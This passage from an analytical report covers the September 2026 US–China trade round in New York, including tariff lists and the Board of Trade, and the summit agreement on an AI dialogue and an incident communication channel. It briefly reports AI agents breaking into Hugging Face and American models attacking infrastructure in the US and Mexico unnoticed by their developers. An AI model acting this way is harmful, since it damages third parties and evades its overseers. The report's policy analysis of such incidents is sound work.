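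A weaker version of Chen's claim fits the facts better. An administration that described AI as a race had publicly offered to tell its main competitor about some of its own AI accidents. Officials elsewhere could cite that offer when they argued for similar arrangements, even if Beijing turned it down. But nobody could yet say whether either government would report an incident that made it look bad.

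## The trade items in New York and the place of the AI proposal among them

Trade took up the rest of the agenda. Global Times reported that on 24 September He Yadong, a MOFCOM spokesman, gave examples of the subjects: carrying out earlier agreements, reciprocal tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the Kuala Lumpur arrangement. He did not mention rare earths or chips, but the negotiators may still have raised them.

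China Daily's *China, US agree to cut tariffs on $30b of goods* (2026) reports that MOFCOM counts further meetings in Washington, up to 23 September, as part of the same round. Some terms published after the summit may therefore date from the Washington meetings rather than the Sunday in New York.

### Tariffs and the Board of Trade

The most definite result of 20 September was the start of the Board of Trade. Trump and Xi had discussed the board in May, and Mueller reported that the Sunday talks covered how to "operationalize" it. That evening Greer told reporters that it "has been made operational".

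The board has a fairly narrow job. Each government picks goods it is content to trade with the other, and both then consider lowering tariffs on them. In May, Greer explained the idea by asking which goods the United States would choose if it picked $30 billion worth to sell to China and $30 billion worth to buy. He also said that Washington no longer expected a comprehensive reform of China's economy, according to The Star's *US to seek public comment on which Chinese goods qualify* (2026). His office, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), calls the approach "managed trade", meaning that governments choose which goods to favour instead of leaving the choice to buyers and sellers. The phrase is in the full title of USTR's *Request for Comments on the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism*, the notice in which it asked companies in June to suggest products.

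Bessent's examples of suitable goods were fireworks and very cheap consumer products. He argued that the United States had no plan to make these at home again and would keep importing them from China whatever the tariff. Evenett (2026), in *The missing deliverable*, recorded these remarks after the May summit and noted that the $30 billion figure was ambiguous because it might have covered trade in both directions combined. American companies had their own reason to want cuts. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2026), which represents American companies that trade with China, told Greer's office that tariffs on household goods raise prices for families without gaining any leverage over Beijing.

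China wanted the two sides' tariff cuts to be equivalent. *On tariffs, China and US ask industry a US$30 billion question* (Wu, 2026) reported that in July MOFCOM was collecting views on the cuts from Chinese companies, local governments and American firms. In early September, Greer said the two governments were "right now doing an exercise" to identify the goods, according to *US, China map goods for balanced trade* (IANS, 2026).

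At the New York meeting, Greer told reporters that the two sides were still discussing which items to put on the list. He said it could cover consumer goods, agricultural goods, energy products and medical devices, the Associated Press reported. Neither side gave a tariff rate or a list of products that day.

The lists came out a week later, on 27 September, and answered Evenett's question by showing that each side had chosen about $30 billion of goods. The US list of imports from China has 77 tariff entries, including plastic tableware, bed linen, umbrellas, playing cards and Christmas ornaments, according to IANS's *US-China tariff plan covers $30 billion each way* (2026). It also covers toys, except those with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or other wireless connections, presumably because American officials regard connected devices from China as a security risk. Greer expected American farm products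 and medical devices to gain better access to China.

The two governments described the same result differently. The title of USTR's statement refers to "recommendations" from the board, and the published framework contains no tariff rate or starting date. MOFCOM announced an arrangement to cut tariffs, with about 90% of the products falling to most-favoured-nation rates, the ordinary tariffs a country charges most of its trading partners. Both descriptions could be accurate if the negotiators had agreed on target rates that still needed domestic approval, and MOFCOM did say that the cuts would begin simultaneously once each government had completed its domestic procedures. On 13 November Bessent was still describing an agreement to identify better tariff terms, according to EconoTimes' *US and China seek better tariff terms for $30 billion in goods* (2026), which suggests the cuts had not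 yet begun.

### What the $30 billion is worth

According to CSIS figures for 2025, $30 billion was 28.3% of US goods exports to China and 9.7% of Chinese goods exports to the United States. Those shares imply exports of about $106 billion and $309 billion, or roughly $415 billion in total goods trade. The two lists together cover $60 billion, about 14% of that trade.

An importer's saving from a tariff cut is the value of the goods multiplied by the size of the cut in percentage points. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the United States put a 12.5% tariff on Chinese goods in July, the top of the 10 to 12.5% range that it applied to dozens of economies. A retailer that imports $1 million of umbrellas pays $125,000 under this tariff. The table shows how much removing all or part of it would save that retailer and all US importers of the listed goods. The $27 billion column is based on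 the assumption that MOFCOM's 90% refers to the value of the goods, which the ministry did not specify.

| Tariff cut | Saving on $1 million of umbrellas | Yearly saving on $27 billion | Yearly saving on $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | $25,000 | $0.68 billion | $0.75 billion |
| 5 points | $50,000 | $1.35 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 12.5 points | $125,000 | $3.38 billion | $3.75 billion |

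These savings are estimates based on importers buying the same amount as before. The real figures could be higher, because some of the goods may also carry older tariffs aimed at China, and a return to most-favoured-nation rates would remove those too. They could also be lower, because the negotiators valued the lists with 2024 trade data, from before the tariff war, and Americans may have bought less of these goods from China since then.

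The $3.4 billion a year matters to the companies concerned, but it equals only about 1.1% of the value of all US imports from China. If Digital Policy Alert's average tariff of 27.2% is weighted by trade, the cut would lower it to about 26%. *All Fun and Games* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, used a trade model to estimate the wider effect and found that US goods exports to the whole world could rise by $10.3 billion a year and China's by $11.0 billion. Rhodium called the tariff announcement the most concrete outcome of the summit.

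Most American tariffs on China did not change. In October Greer's office decided to keep tariffs from Trump's first term on some $50 billion of Chinese goods, more than the board's whole import list, after American businesses asked it to continue them, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*.

### Rare earths

The Americans arrived in New York with a long-standing complaint about critical minerals. Greer had told the Senate in July that the United States was not getting enough of them from China (Seth, 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*). At the end of that month, Bessent pressed He Lifeng in a video call to honour China's commitments on rare-earth exports and farm purchases. ANI's *US Presses China on Rare Earths Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting* (2026) reported the call along with a warning from the International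 Energy Agency that China's controls could put $6.5 trillion a year of production at risk. That sum is the value of the output that depends on the metals, which are themselves worth far less.

In the same call, China expressed its own "serious concern" about new US trade curbs, according to The Star's *China voices ‘serious concern’ over new US curbs in trade talks* (2026). Each government was therefore asking the other to loosen restrictions.

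The delegations very probably discussed critical minerals on 20 September. Sources had told Curi and Caputo to expect it, and Reuters listed the minerals alongside AI and trade in its report on the start of the talks. But the published accounts of the evening briefing contain no new Chinese promise on shipments. The round's main contribution was indirect, through the Kuala Lumpur arrangement. That arrangement includes China's suspension of its October 2025 controls, so extending the arrangement would presumably keep those controls on hold. An extension would not remove the licensing rules of April 2025.

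### Chips and what Greer excluded

According to Caixin, Greer said that US export controls on advanced AI chips and semiconductor manufacturing equipment, and similar issues, were not on the agenda of the AI-related consultations. As Caixin reported the remark, he did not say whether the controls came up in the trade part of the talks.

Other coverage omitted that limit. Stanciuc wrote that the controls "were excluded", without specifying from what, and described them as what Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. A reader could easily conclude that chips were not mentioned at all that day, which is more than Greer is known to have claimed.

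Some evidence suggests that the United States also kept chips out of the trade negotiations. According to the summary at the top of the Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026), published the day after Trump received Xi at the White House, high-tech US chips were excluded from the talks to protect America's technological advantages. The newspaper labels the summary as AI-generated, so its exact wording deserves little weight, but the position it describes fits Greer's approach since the spring. In May he welcomed the Board of Trade partly because "we can argue forever about export controls and all these other things", according to NTD's *US Seeks Public Comment on New Trade Board With China*. The board was a way to make progress on goods such as umbrellas and soybeans while the two countries kept arguing about those issues.

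The trade talks almost certainly covered one export control, the Affiliates Rule, at least indirectly. The Kuala Lumpur arrangement suspended the rule, so negotiators who discuss extending the arrangement must decide what happens to the suspension. The rule determines which companies face restrictions, while the controls Greer mentioned determine which chips and machines need permission. Either can affect a Chinese firm that wants American technology.

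Washington does not appear to have been negotiating over its advanced-chip controls in New York, but whether the Chinese side brought them up is unknown. He Lifeng could have done so during the meeting, which lasted more than nine hours, even if they were not on the agenda. Nikkei had reported that Beijing hoped to reopen the subject at the summit.

### Preparing the summit

Both delegations also had to prepare for the meeting between Trump and Xi four days later. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said in July that the boards of trade and investment could be among the "concrete deliverables" before Xi's visit, Wu reported.

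On Sunday evening Bessent and Greer announced that they had laid the groundwork for the leaders' talks. The Board of Trade was ready to start, but the lists of goods were unfinished. The extension of the truce was still under discussion, and its two-month term had not yet been made public. The US had proposed the notification mechanism, but China had not answered.

### How the AI proposal fitted

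The AI proposal may have been a separate item that happened to share negotiators and a date with the trade items, a bargaining chip for trade concessions, or a result that the United States wanted ready for the summit. The evidence favours a mixture of the first and last explanations, and gives little support to the idea that the proposal was a bargaining chip.

Officials treated AI as a subject of its own before, during and after the meeting. On 19 September a person familiar with the planning described the agenda as AI security, trade and other economic issues, according to AsiaOne's *US Treasury's Bessent, China's He to meet on Sunday at JPMorgan headquarters* (2026). Bessent spoke of an engagement "on trade and AI". Greer's remark that chips were outside the agenda of the AI discussions is better evidence, because it implies that those discussions had an agenda, or at least agreed limits.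 He Yadong also reported the AI dialogue separately from the trade subjects.

The separation had limits, though, because the same institution and people handled AI and trade. He Yadong placed the dialogue "under" the trade consultation mechanism. When MOFCOM published its results on 28 September, the same official announced the tariff cuts, the farm working group and the AI arrangements.

Several circumstances could support a suspicion that one government exchanged a concession on AI safety for one on trade. China wanted access to advanced chips and the United States wanted rare earths. Both matter for AI hardware, so the trade dispute was already connected to the competition in AI. The truce was due to expire in seven weeks. Bessent had threatened in July to sanction Chinese AI companies and could offer to withdraw that threat. He Lifeng was responsible for both trade and AI on the Chinese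 side, so he and Bessent were well placed to negotiate such an exchange.

No public evidence shows that the two governments exchanged concessions on the AI proposal for concessions on trade. Greer ruled out discussing, as part of the AI talks, the controls that China would most naturally have asked for in return. The tariff cuts did not need an AI concession to balance them, because each government was offering cuts on about $30 billion of the other's goods. Greer's office had begun consulting companies on the goods on 2 June (USTR, 2026), more than three months before Bessent made his AI proposal. China would also receive warnings as well as send them, so it is not obvious which side would have owed the other a concession. A private understanding remains possible, but a serious exchange would probably have left some trace, such as a condition in one government's statement or a leak from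 an official who disliked the terms.

The summit explains the proposal's timing well. Bessent made the proposal four days before the summit, where the leaders were to consider it, The News International reported. The Board of Trade was on the same schedule. After the summit, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents, which makes it more likely that Bessent intended his proposal for the leaders from the start.

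The summit probably explains why Bessent made the idea public when he did, but the choice of incident notification owes more to the situation in Washington. Trump had just rejected a slowdown, and a warning system was one of the few safety measures left. The leaders needed something to announce at the summit, but AI had been on the bilateral agenda since May, and Bessent could have offered them a joint statement of principles or another meeting. The mechanism also did not look like a finished result on 20 September, with no published text and no response from Beijing.

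### AI safety in a trade channel

The main argument for using the trade channel is access to senior officials. An administration official had defended Bessent's role by saying that he and Greer already led on China. On the Chinese side, a warning sent to He Lifeng would directly reach a member of the Political Bureau. A new forum would have needed time to get that level of attention, and the separate forum for the 2024 AI talks met only once.

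The trade negotiators also stay in touch between rounds. Bessent and Greer spoke to He Lifeng by video at the end of July and again on 6 November, according to USTR. The full rounds are irregular, with eight in 16 months but two gaps of more than four months. These gaps would be a serious weakness if notices had to wait for a meeting, which is one reason to have a separate procedure for sending them.

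People who have negotiated with each other for a long time may be more likely to believe each other when something goes wrong. George Chen commented favourably on the New York talks for a similar reason, as he valued the agreement to keep talking. The channel had also stayed open despite considerable friction that summer. China protested about US trade curbs in July, and American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in early September, but He Lifeng still came to New York and discussed AI.

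The same history is also an argument against making incident notification depend on the trade negotiators. Had it depended on them in the autumn of 2025, when the truce nearly collapsed, either government could have stopped sending notices to apply pressure, or might have mistaken an honest warning for a negotiating tactic. A dangerous AI incident could easily happen during a tariff dispute, and the two governments would then most need to trust each other's messages.

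Greer kept chips out of the AI discussion, which temporarily answered Lizzi C. Lee's question about safety cooperation under US chip controls. This kept out a dispute that could have taken over the discussion, but it also meant the discussion offered Beijing nothing on the issue it cared about most. Chinese officials therefore had reason to agree only if they valued the warnings themselves.

The other objection is that the trade negotiators lack the expertise to judge an AI incident. Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng are economic officials, and the people who could judge one work in cybersecurity agencies, intelligence services and AI companies. A trade official who received a report that AI agents had broken into a network would have to pass it to someone who could tell whether it was an accident or an attack. Each extra step would take time that a government would not have in the cases the hotline's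 advocates feared most.

The Board of Trade's rules name Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng as principals. Deputies from both sides are to meet at least every quarter, monitor trade in the listed goods and propose changes to the lists, which the governments expect to adjust no more than once a year, IANS reported. By 27 September the two governments had published more about who would oversee trade in these goods than about who would answer a warning of an AI incident.

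The lack of expertise is the easier objection to answer, because negotiators can bring specialists into the existing talks, as China did for TikTok in Madrid. The Board of Trade already has a working group on agriculture, which is due to meet before the end of 2026. A similar group for AI could include the officials who investigate cyberattacks, leaving Bessent and He Lifeng to handle incidents that need a political decision.

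## How China described the AI discussion, 20 to 24 September 2026

Xinhua published China's official account of the New York talks on its website at 10:03 on Monday 21 September, Beijing time, about two hours after Bessent told reporters about the notification mechanism. The Chinese text, *中美经贸磋商在美国纽约举行* (2026), has two sentences, one naming the negotiators and the other covering everything they discussed. AI comes at the end and takes up 14 of roughly 155 characters. The headline, which means "China–US economic and trade consultations held in New York, United States", does not mention AI.

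### The wording of the readout

The closing clause is "并就人工智能有关问题举行对话", or "and held a dialogue on issues related to artificial intelligence". Xinhua's English version, which China Daily ran under the headline *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), makes the clause a separate sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." The plural is probably the translator's choice rather than a sign of several sessions. Chinese nouns usually have no plural form, so 对话 (*duihua*) can mean one dialogue or several.

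In the rest of the second sentence, Xinhua reported that the two sides, guided by the consensus between their presidents, had "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on how to carry out the results of earlier rounds and promote trade and investment. In the Chinese sentence, those adjectives apply only to the trade exchanges, and Xinhua did not characterise the AI dialogue.

The readout does not mention AI incidents, notification or the American proposal. It also omits the two sides' agreement to talk about AI again, and does not indicate whether the officials discussed chips or the alleged copying of American models.

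Xinhua omitted the notification mechanism from its text, but it also left out most of the trade results, including tariff cuts and the Board of Trade, which Greer had just declared operational. Beijing had no obvious reason to hide progress on either, so the mechanism's omission is weak evidence that China disliked it.

China Daily's headline put AI first, but the article was Xinhua's short text with no added information, and it contained only one sentence on AI.

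### Comparison with earlier readouts

Chinese readouts of trade talks reuse many of the same phrases, so comparing them helps show which wording is new. The table covers New York and three earlier rounds. The London entry is based on *中美经贸磋商机制首次会议在英国伦敦举行*, a Chinese account carried by the web portal NetEase. The Paris entry is based on the Xinhua text in ANTARA, and the South Korean one on Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges in S. Korea* (2026).

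| Round | Description of the talks | He Lifeng's remarks | Results | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | "Candid" and "in-depth" | Long statement of China's position | Framework agreed in principle | Not mentioned |
| Paris, March 2026 | "Candid, in-depth and constructive" | Long, with complaints about US tariffs and sanctions | "Some new consensus" and a plan to study a trade and investment body | Not mentioned |
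| South Korea, May 2026 | "Candid, in-depth and constructive" | None | None | Not mentioned |
| New York, September 2026 | "Candid, in-depth and constructive" | None | None | One clause |

The adjectives "candid", "in-depth" and "constructive" carry little information, because they could describe a friendly meeting or a tense one. They appear in the Paris readout, in which He Lifeng criticised the new American import surcharge, investigations into Chinese trade practices and sanctions on companies. A Global Times headline also applied them to the July video call in which he protested about US trade curbs.

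China's report on the South Korea round is the closest match for its report on New York. In both cases the negotiators met shortly before a summit, and Xinhua published a few sentences with no results and no statement from He Lifeng. Both reports also refer to "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation". The Paris readout was much longer and included a summary of the American position. A short report was therefore normal for a round held just before the presidents met, though not for the series as a whole.

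None of the three earlier texts contains anything like the AI clause. According to Fudan University's analysis, the trade teams dealt with AI before the May summit. If so, China left those exchanges out of its public account.

The Foreign Ministry had already used the word "dialogue" in May for what the presidents agreed on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. By using the same word in September, Beijing could report that something the presidents had already approved was under way, without committing itself to anything further. The choice of word is not good evidence of much more than that, because the London readout also called the trade talks a "dialogue".

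### Li Chenggang's remarks

Li Chenggang, the trade negotiator, gave the only reported Chinese comment from the talks themselves. Stanciuc wrote that Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI was among the subjects. Li was apparently assessing the talks as a whole, so his remark does not show what the Chinese side thought of the notification mechanism.

The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported his comments in slightly more detail in *川習會前會! 紐約中美經貿談判* (2026). It paraphrased Li as saying that the two sides had talked about trade and investment and had "opened a dialogue" (開啟對話) on AI. "Opened" suggests that more talks would follow, whereas the readout's "held" could describe a single conversation. The difference is small, and without a transcript it is impossible to tell whether Li himself used the word 開啟.

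### The Foreign Ministry's answers

Over the next four days, foreign reporters in Beijing repeatedly asked Guo Jiakun, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, about the New York talks. On 21 September The New York Times asked what progress He Lifeng and Bessent had made. Guo referred to the readout and added, "I have no further information to offer," according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026* (2026).

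A Sky News reporter asked more pointed questions the next day. The reporter mentioned the possible notification mechanism and asked whether the summit would produce specific measures on AI, and whether China believed the American overtures were made in good faith or thought the United States wanted to hold back China's AI industry. According to the ministry's transcript for 22 September, Guo again cited the readout and referred the reporter to the "competent authorities". He did not answer the question about good faith, though he could easily have used it to criticise the proposal.

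When Sky News asked again later in the press conference, Guo said only that China had made its position on AI clear many times and that all parties should work together for open and inclusive development. China Daily's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development for good* (2026) reported this second answer but not the first, and did not mention that anyone had asked about incident notification.

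The transcript for 23 September contains no question about the AI talks. On 24 September, a New York Times reporter told Guo that Bessent had now said the two countries had *agreed* to set up a formal dialogue on AI, including an "incident line" for communicating about AI safety incidents. This was a stronger claim than on Sunday, when Bessent had spoken of a proposal. The reporter asked whether China had agreed to the dialogue and the notification system, and Guo gave the same two-part reply as before, according to the ministry's transcript for that day. He spoke in the early hours of the morning in Washington, where Trump and Xi were to meet later that day.

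Guo's reply was neither a confirmation nor a denial. He also referred reporters to the competent authorities that week when they asked about rare-earth deliveries, an extension of the tariff truce and possible trade talks in Hong Kong in October. The Foreign Ministry does not run the trade negotiations, so its spokesman had an ordinary bureaucratic reason not to speak for the officials who do.

Chinese news outlets reported on the US proposal. Caixin put the notification mechanism in a headline on 21 September, and Yicai, a business news outlet, published Guo's exchange with The New York Times three days later. Yicai called the "incident line" an "emergency hotline" (紧急联络热线) in its headline. The authorities do not seem to have treated the proposal as too sensitive to mention, although officials avoided discussing it themselves.

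### MOFCOM's statement of 24 September

MOFCOM spokesman He Yadong told the press on the afternoon of 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. He spoke at about the same time as Guo, who would not give details.

Global Times' headline, "China, US hold first dialogue on AI", is misleading without the words about the consultation mechanism that follow. The dialogue was the first only under that mechanism, since the two countries had also discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

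The Chinese newspaper International Business Daily carried a fuller version of the statement in *中美第八轮经贸磋商达成多项共识* (2026). In it, He Yadong said that He Lifeng and Bessent had held the AI dialogue as the "lead persons" (牵头人) of their respective sides. This confirmed that He Lifeng, the vice premier, had handled the subject himself. He Yadong did not name Greer in that sentence, although Greer took part in the round.

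Unlike Xinhua, MOFCOM's He Yadong named specific trade subjects, such as tariff cuts and the extension of the truce. He said the two sides had reached "multiple points of consensus". In the Chinese text, he used that phrase in the sentence about trade and did not claim any consensus in the next sentence, which was about AI. He gave no terms for the trade agreements either.

He ended by saying that China would stay in close contact with the United States on "follow-up work" under the consultation mechanism. He did not say whether that work included AI, though it could, since the dialogue had taken place under the same mechanism. By the time the presidents met, no Chinese official had publicly described, accepted or rejected the notification mechanism.

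### Why China did not mention the proposal

Xinhua's first readout was only two sentences long and left out even the Board of Trade, so its length explains much of what it omitted. Length does not explain why, when reporters asked directly about the mechanism over the following days, MOFCOM added detail on trade but almost none on AI. By then, officials must have either decided not to say more about AI or lacked permission to.

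The later record best fits the explanation that China wanted to leave the announcement to the leaders. The proposal was due to go to the summit, so a public answer from He Lifeng's team on 20 September would have pre-empted Xi. China had followed a similar sequence in May. Its negotiators issued a readout that reported no results on 13 May, the presidents met on 14 and 15 May, and on 19 May the Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement to hold an AI dialogue.

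On 24 September Reuters asked Guo whether China had agreed to the two-month extension of the tariff truce, to 10 January, that Bessent had announced. Guo referred the reporter to the competent authorities, much as he did with the question about AI incidents. China had said in May that it was willing to extend the truce, and the two governments later confirmed the new date. In that case at least, Guo's refusal to confirm an American announcement did not mean that China objected to it. The comparison is limited because China had never publicly supported incident notification.

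Chinese officials became more forthcoming after the summit. On 26 September a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the presidents had discussed AI in depth, and answered a question about why the American readout used the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that China respected the American choice of term. MOFCOM published its own account of the AI arrangements on 28 September. By then, China's summit text had confirmed a communication channel for AI incidents.

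Lack of time may also have contributed. No public source gives the date the Chinese delegation first received the proposal. If it arrived on 20 September, He Lifeng would have had to consult Beijing overnight and might well have had no authority to answer before he left the building. Lü Ningsi, a commentator at the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, suggested in *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”* (2026) that China was avoiding fixing the details too early, while the Americans wanted concrete results to show their public. This was his own interpretation, but it fits the difference between Bessent's briefing and the Chinese statements.

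Missing details were probably not the main reason for China's silence in September. Important details were still unexplained in mid-November, long after China had accepted the general idea.

China may also have had reservations about the proposal itself. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported that Guo had called for "true multilateralism" five days before the talks, and a warning system for two governments did not fit easily with that call. China also had reason to be wary of an American offer that came soon after the accusations of distillation, and from an administration that had kept chip controls out of the AI talks.

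On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether China was adjusting its position on AI governance. The Russian state agency Sputnik published the question in full in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The reporter said that China had favoured broad international cooperation, including ethical guidelines and procedures to keep AI under human control, while the United States preferred a limited arrangement covering AI safety and warnings between particular parties. The new mechanism, the reporter said, seemed closer to the US approach.

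Guo did not dispute the description or say that China had changed its mind. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) quotes him as calling the bilateral dialogue "an important pathway" for developing AI for good, though he maintained that the United Nations should be the main channel. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he said China was willing to use the dialogue "and other channels" with the United States. He treated talks with Washington as an addition to the UN's work, which makes the two approaches compatible. He answered after the summit, so his answer does not establish what Chinese officials thought on 20 September.

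China later agreed to a deal, so any reservations were not strong enough to stop one, but they could still have affected its terms. A "communication channel" sounds less demanding than a "notification mechanism", because governments can have a channel without any duty to use it. Chinese negotiators may have asked for the looser wording, but the change may equally have come from Washington, since Bessent was reportedly speaking of an "incident line" before the presidents met. Without the drafts or an account from someone at the talks, it is impossible to tell which side wanted the new wording.

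## What Trump and Xi agreed, 23 to 25 September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to set up a recurring AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Each government published its own account of the agreement, as in May, but this time both accounts mentioned AI.

The White House released its fact sheet on Xi's three-day visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 23:29 on Friday 25 September, after the visit had ended. Beijing did not comment immediately, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China's own list of eight points was public by 16:06 on Saturday, Beijing time, about four and a half hours after the fact sheet. Caixin put the AI channel in its headline, *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026).

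It was already Saturday in Asia when the fact sheet came out, so some reports date both statements to Saturday. One such report is the Associated Press story from Bangkok by Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

### The two texts on AI

The table compares the sentences on AI. The American wording comes from *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap in The Korea Times. China's English text comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the Chinese original comes from *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) by the state broadcaster CCTV News.

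| Subject | White House | China, in English | China, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Same | Same |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" | In November this year |
| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |
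| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI | 人工智能, the ordinary word for AI |

The two English versions are so similar that officials very probably worked from a shared draft. Neither government can easily claim later that the phrase "communication channel" was only the other's description.

The remaining differences are small. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, while China agreed to establish it. Both texts refer to the "next exchange", which implies an earlier one, presumably the New York talks of 20 September. Unlike "in November", "by November" would have allowed a session in October.

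Yonhap thought the next exchange probably meant the meeting between Trump and Xi at the November Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese original makes that less likely because it refers to the next session of the dialogue (下次对话). Wu also reported that an AI-specific dialogue was planned for November. Neither government gave a date for the incident channel.

China's list also separates AI from trade. The presidents endorse the trade teams' results in point five, but the AI arrangements are in point seven, even though MOFCOM had described the New York AI dialogue as part of the trade consultation mechanism. The list does not settle whether Bessent and He Lifeng would stay in charge of AI. It also does not mention that the channel began as an American proposal. Berkowitz (2026) made that connection in the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"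 dialogue amid AI tensions*, noting that Bessent had focused on creating the channel at the talks the weekend before.

### The term "super intelligence"

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump had said that all US documents would use the new term. Yonhap reported that he called it "much more accurate" because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake".

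Accounts of the term's origin differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) traces it to a social media post in which Trump complained about the word AI. Kartashov (2026), *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ*, wrote in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that Trump proposed it in his UN General Assembly speech and that the State Department adopted it almost at once. Trump may well have used the term in both the post and the speech.

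China's list does not use the term in either language. If the two sides did agree on terminology, the agreement probably let each government use its own word.

The White House uses "SI", short for "superintelligence", as a new name for AI in general, so "SI incidents" evidently refers to AI incidents in general. China's reference to "AI incidents" supports this reading. The term could still cause confusion, because AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July.

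### From notification to communication

Bessent had proposed on 20 September that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The agreed text contains neither the duty to notify nor the reference to national security.

The same change appears in Chinese, so it is not an accident of translation. Caixin had translated Bessent's "notification mechanism" as 通报机制, and 通报 (*tongbao*) means to inform someone officially. China's list uses 沟通渠道, "communication channel", and 沟通 (*goutong*) simply means to communicate.

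According to Berkowitz, some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in 1963 so that their leaders could talk in a crisis, but it did not oblige them to report anything. In 1971 they signed a separate agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The summit texts describe something like the 1963 hotline, while Bessent's proposal was closer to the 1971 agreement.

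No sentence in the agreed wording requires either government to warn the other about a dangerous incident. A government that knew of one and kept quiet would not clearly have broken a promise, though the other could complain that it had ignored the purpose of the channel.

The practical loss may be smaller than it looks. Bessent's idea was apparently also a political understanding, and each government would have judged for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report. A government determined to hide an incident could have done so under either version, though under Bessent's it would have needed an excuse.

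The new wording also has an advantage, because communication goes both ways. Suppose AI agents running on American servers broke into a Chinese bank and the US government did not yet know. Washington could not send a warning, but Chinese officials could use a communication channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate. The security specialists who had proposed a hotline were worried about a similar situation. The agreed channel is also broader on paper, since it is for AI incidents in general and the published sentences do not limit it to those that affect national security.

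Berkowitz pointed out it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The summit also did not publicly settle the other practical questions left open on 20 September.

The published sentences give AI companies no role. However, Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended the state dinner on Thursday, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). OpenAI had called that week for governments worldwide and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, which would be a much larger network than a link between two governments.

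A two-country channel would also leave out other countries that an incident affects. Kartashov wrote that some American models had carried out cyberattacks on digital infrastructure in the United States and Mexico, and that their developers were slow to find out. If his account is right, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted Mexico, and the Americans might have had nothing to report until the developers noticed.

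### The military memorandum

At the summit, the Chinese and American militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum "as soon as possible" on how to prevent crises and communicate during them. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though the two are easy to confuse. China's text places it after the eight points and does not connect it with AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also describes it as additional to the eight outcomes.

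The memorandum is between armed forces and would usually concern events such as a collision between ships or aircraft. The AI channel could cover civilian incidents, such as a break-in at a company. An AI system that attacked a military network might fall under both, and neither government has said which it would use. The militaries promised a signed document, but the published texts do not promise one for AI.

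Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the summit's working-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis-management arrangements suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable and less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship. His reading of the plan is reasonable, but neither the AI channel nor the memorandum was ready to use in September.

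### The trade results

The presidents endorsed the results of the New York round and told their governments to carry them out. China's list includes the Board of Trade, the arrangement for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and the extension of the Kuala Lumpur arrangement.

Bessent announced the extension of the trade truce on Wednesday 23 September, as Trump was welcoming Xi at an air base outside Washington. China's embassy had no immediate comment, according to *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026). IANS's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026) reported that the truce would run for two more months, until 10 January 2027. Wu wrote that the leaders agreed to the extension during the summit, but Bessent announced it the day before their main talks, so the negotiators had evidently settled it beforehand.

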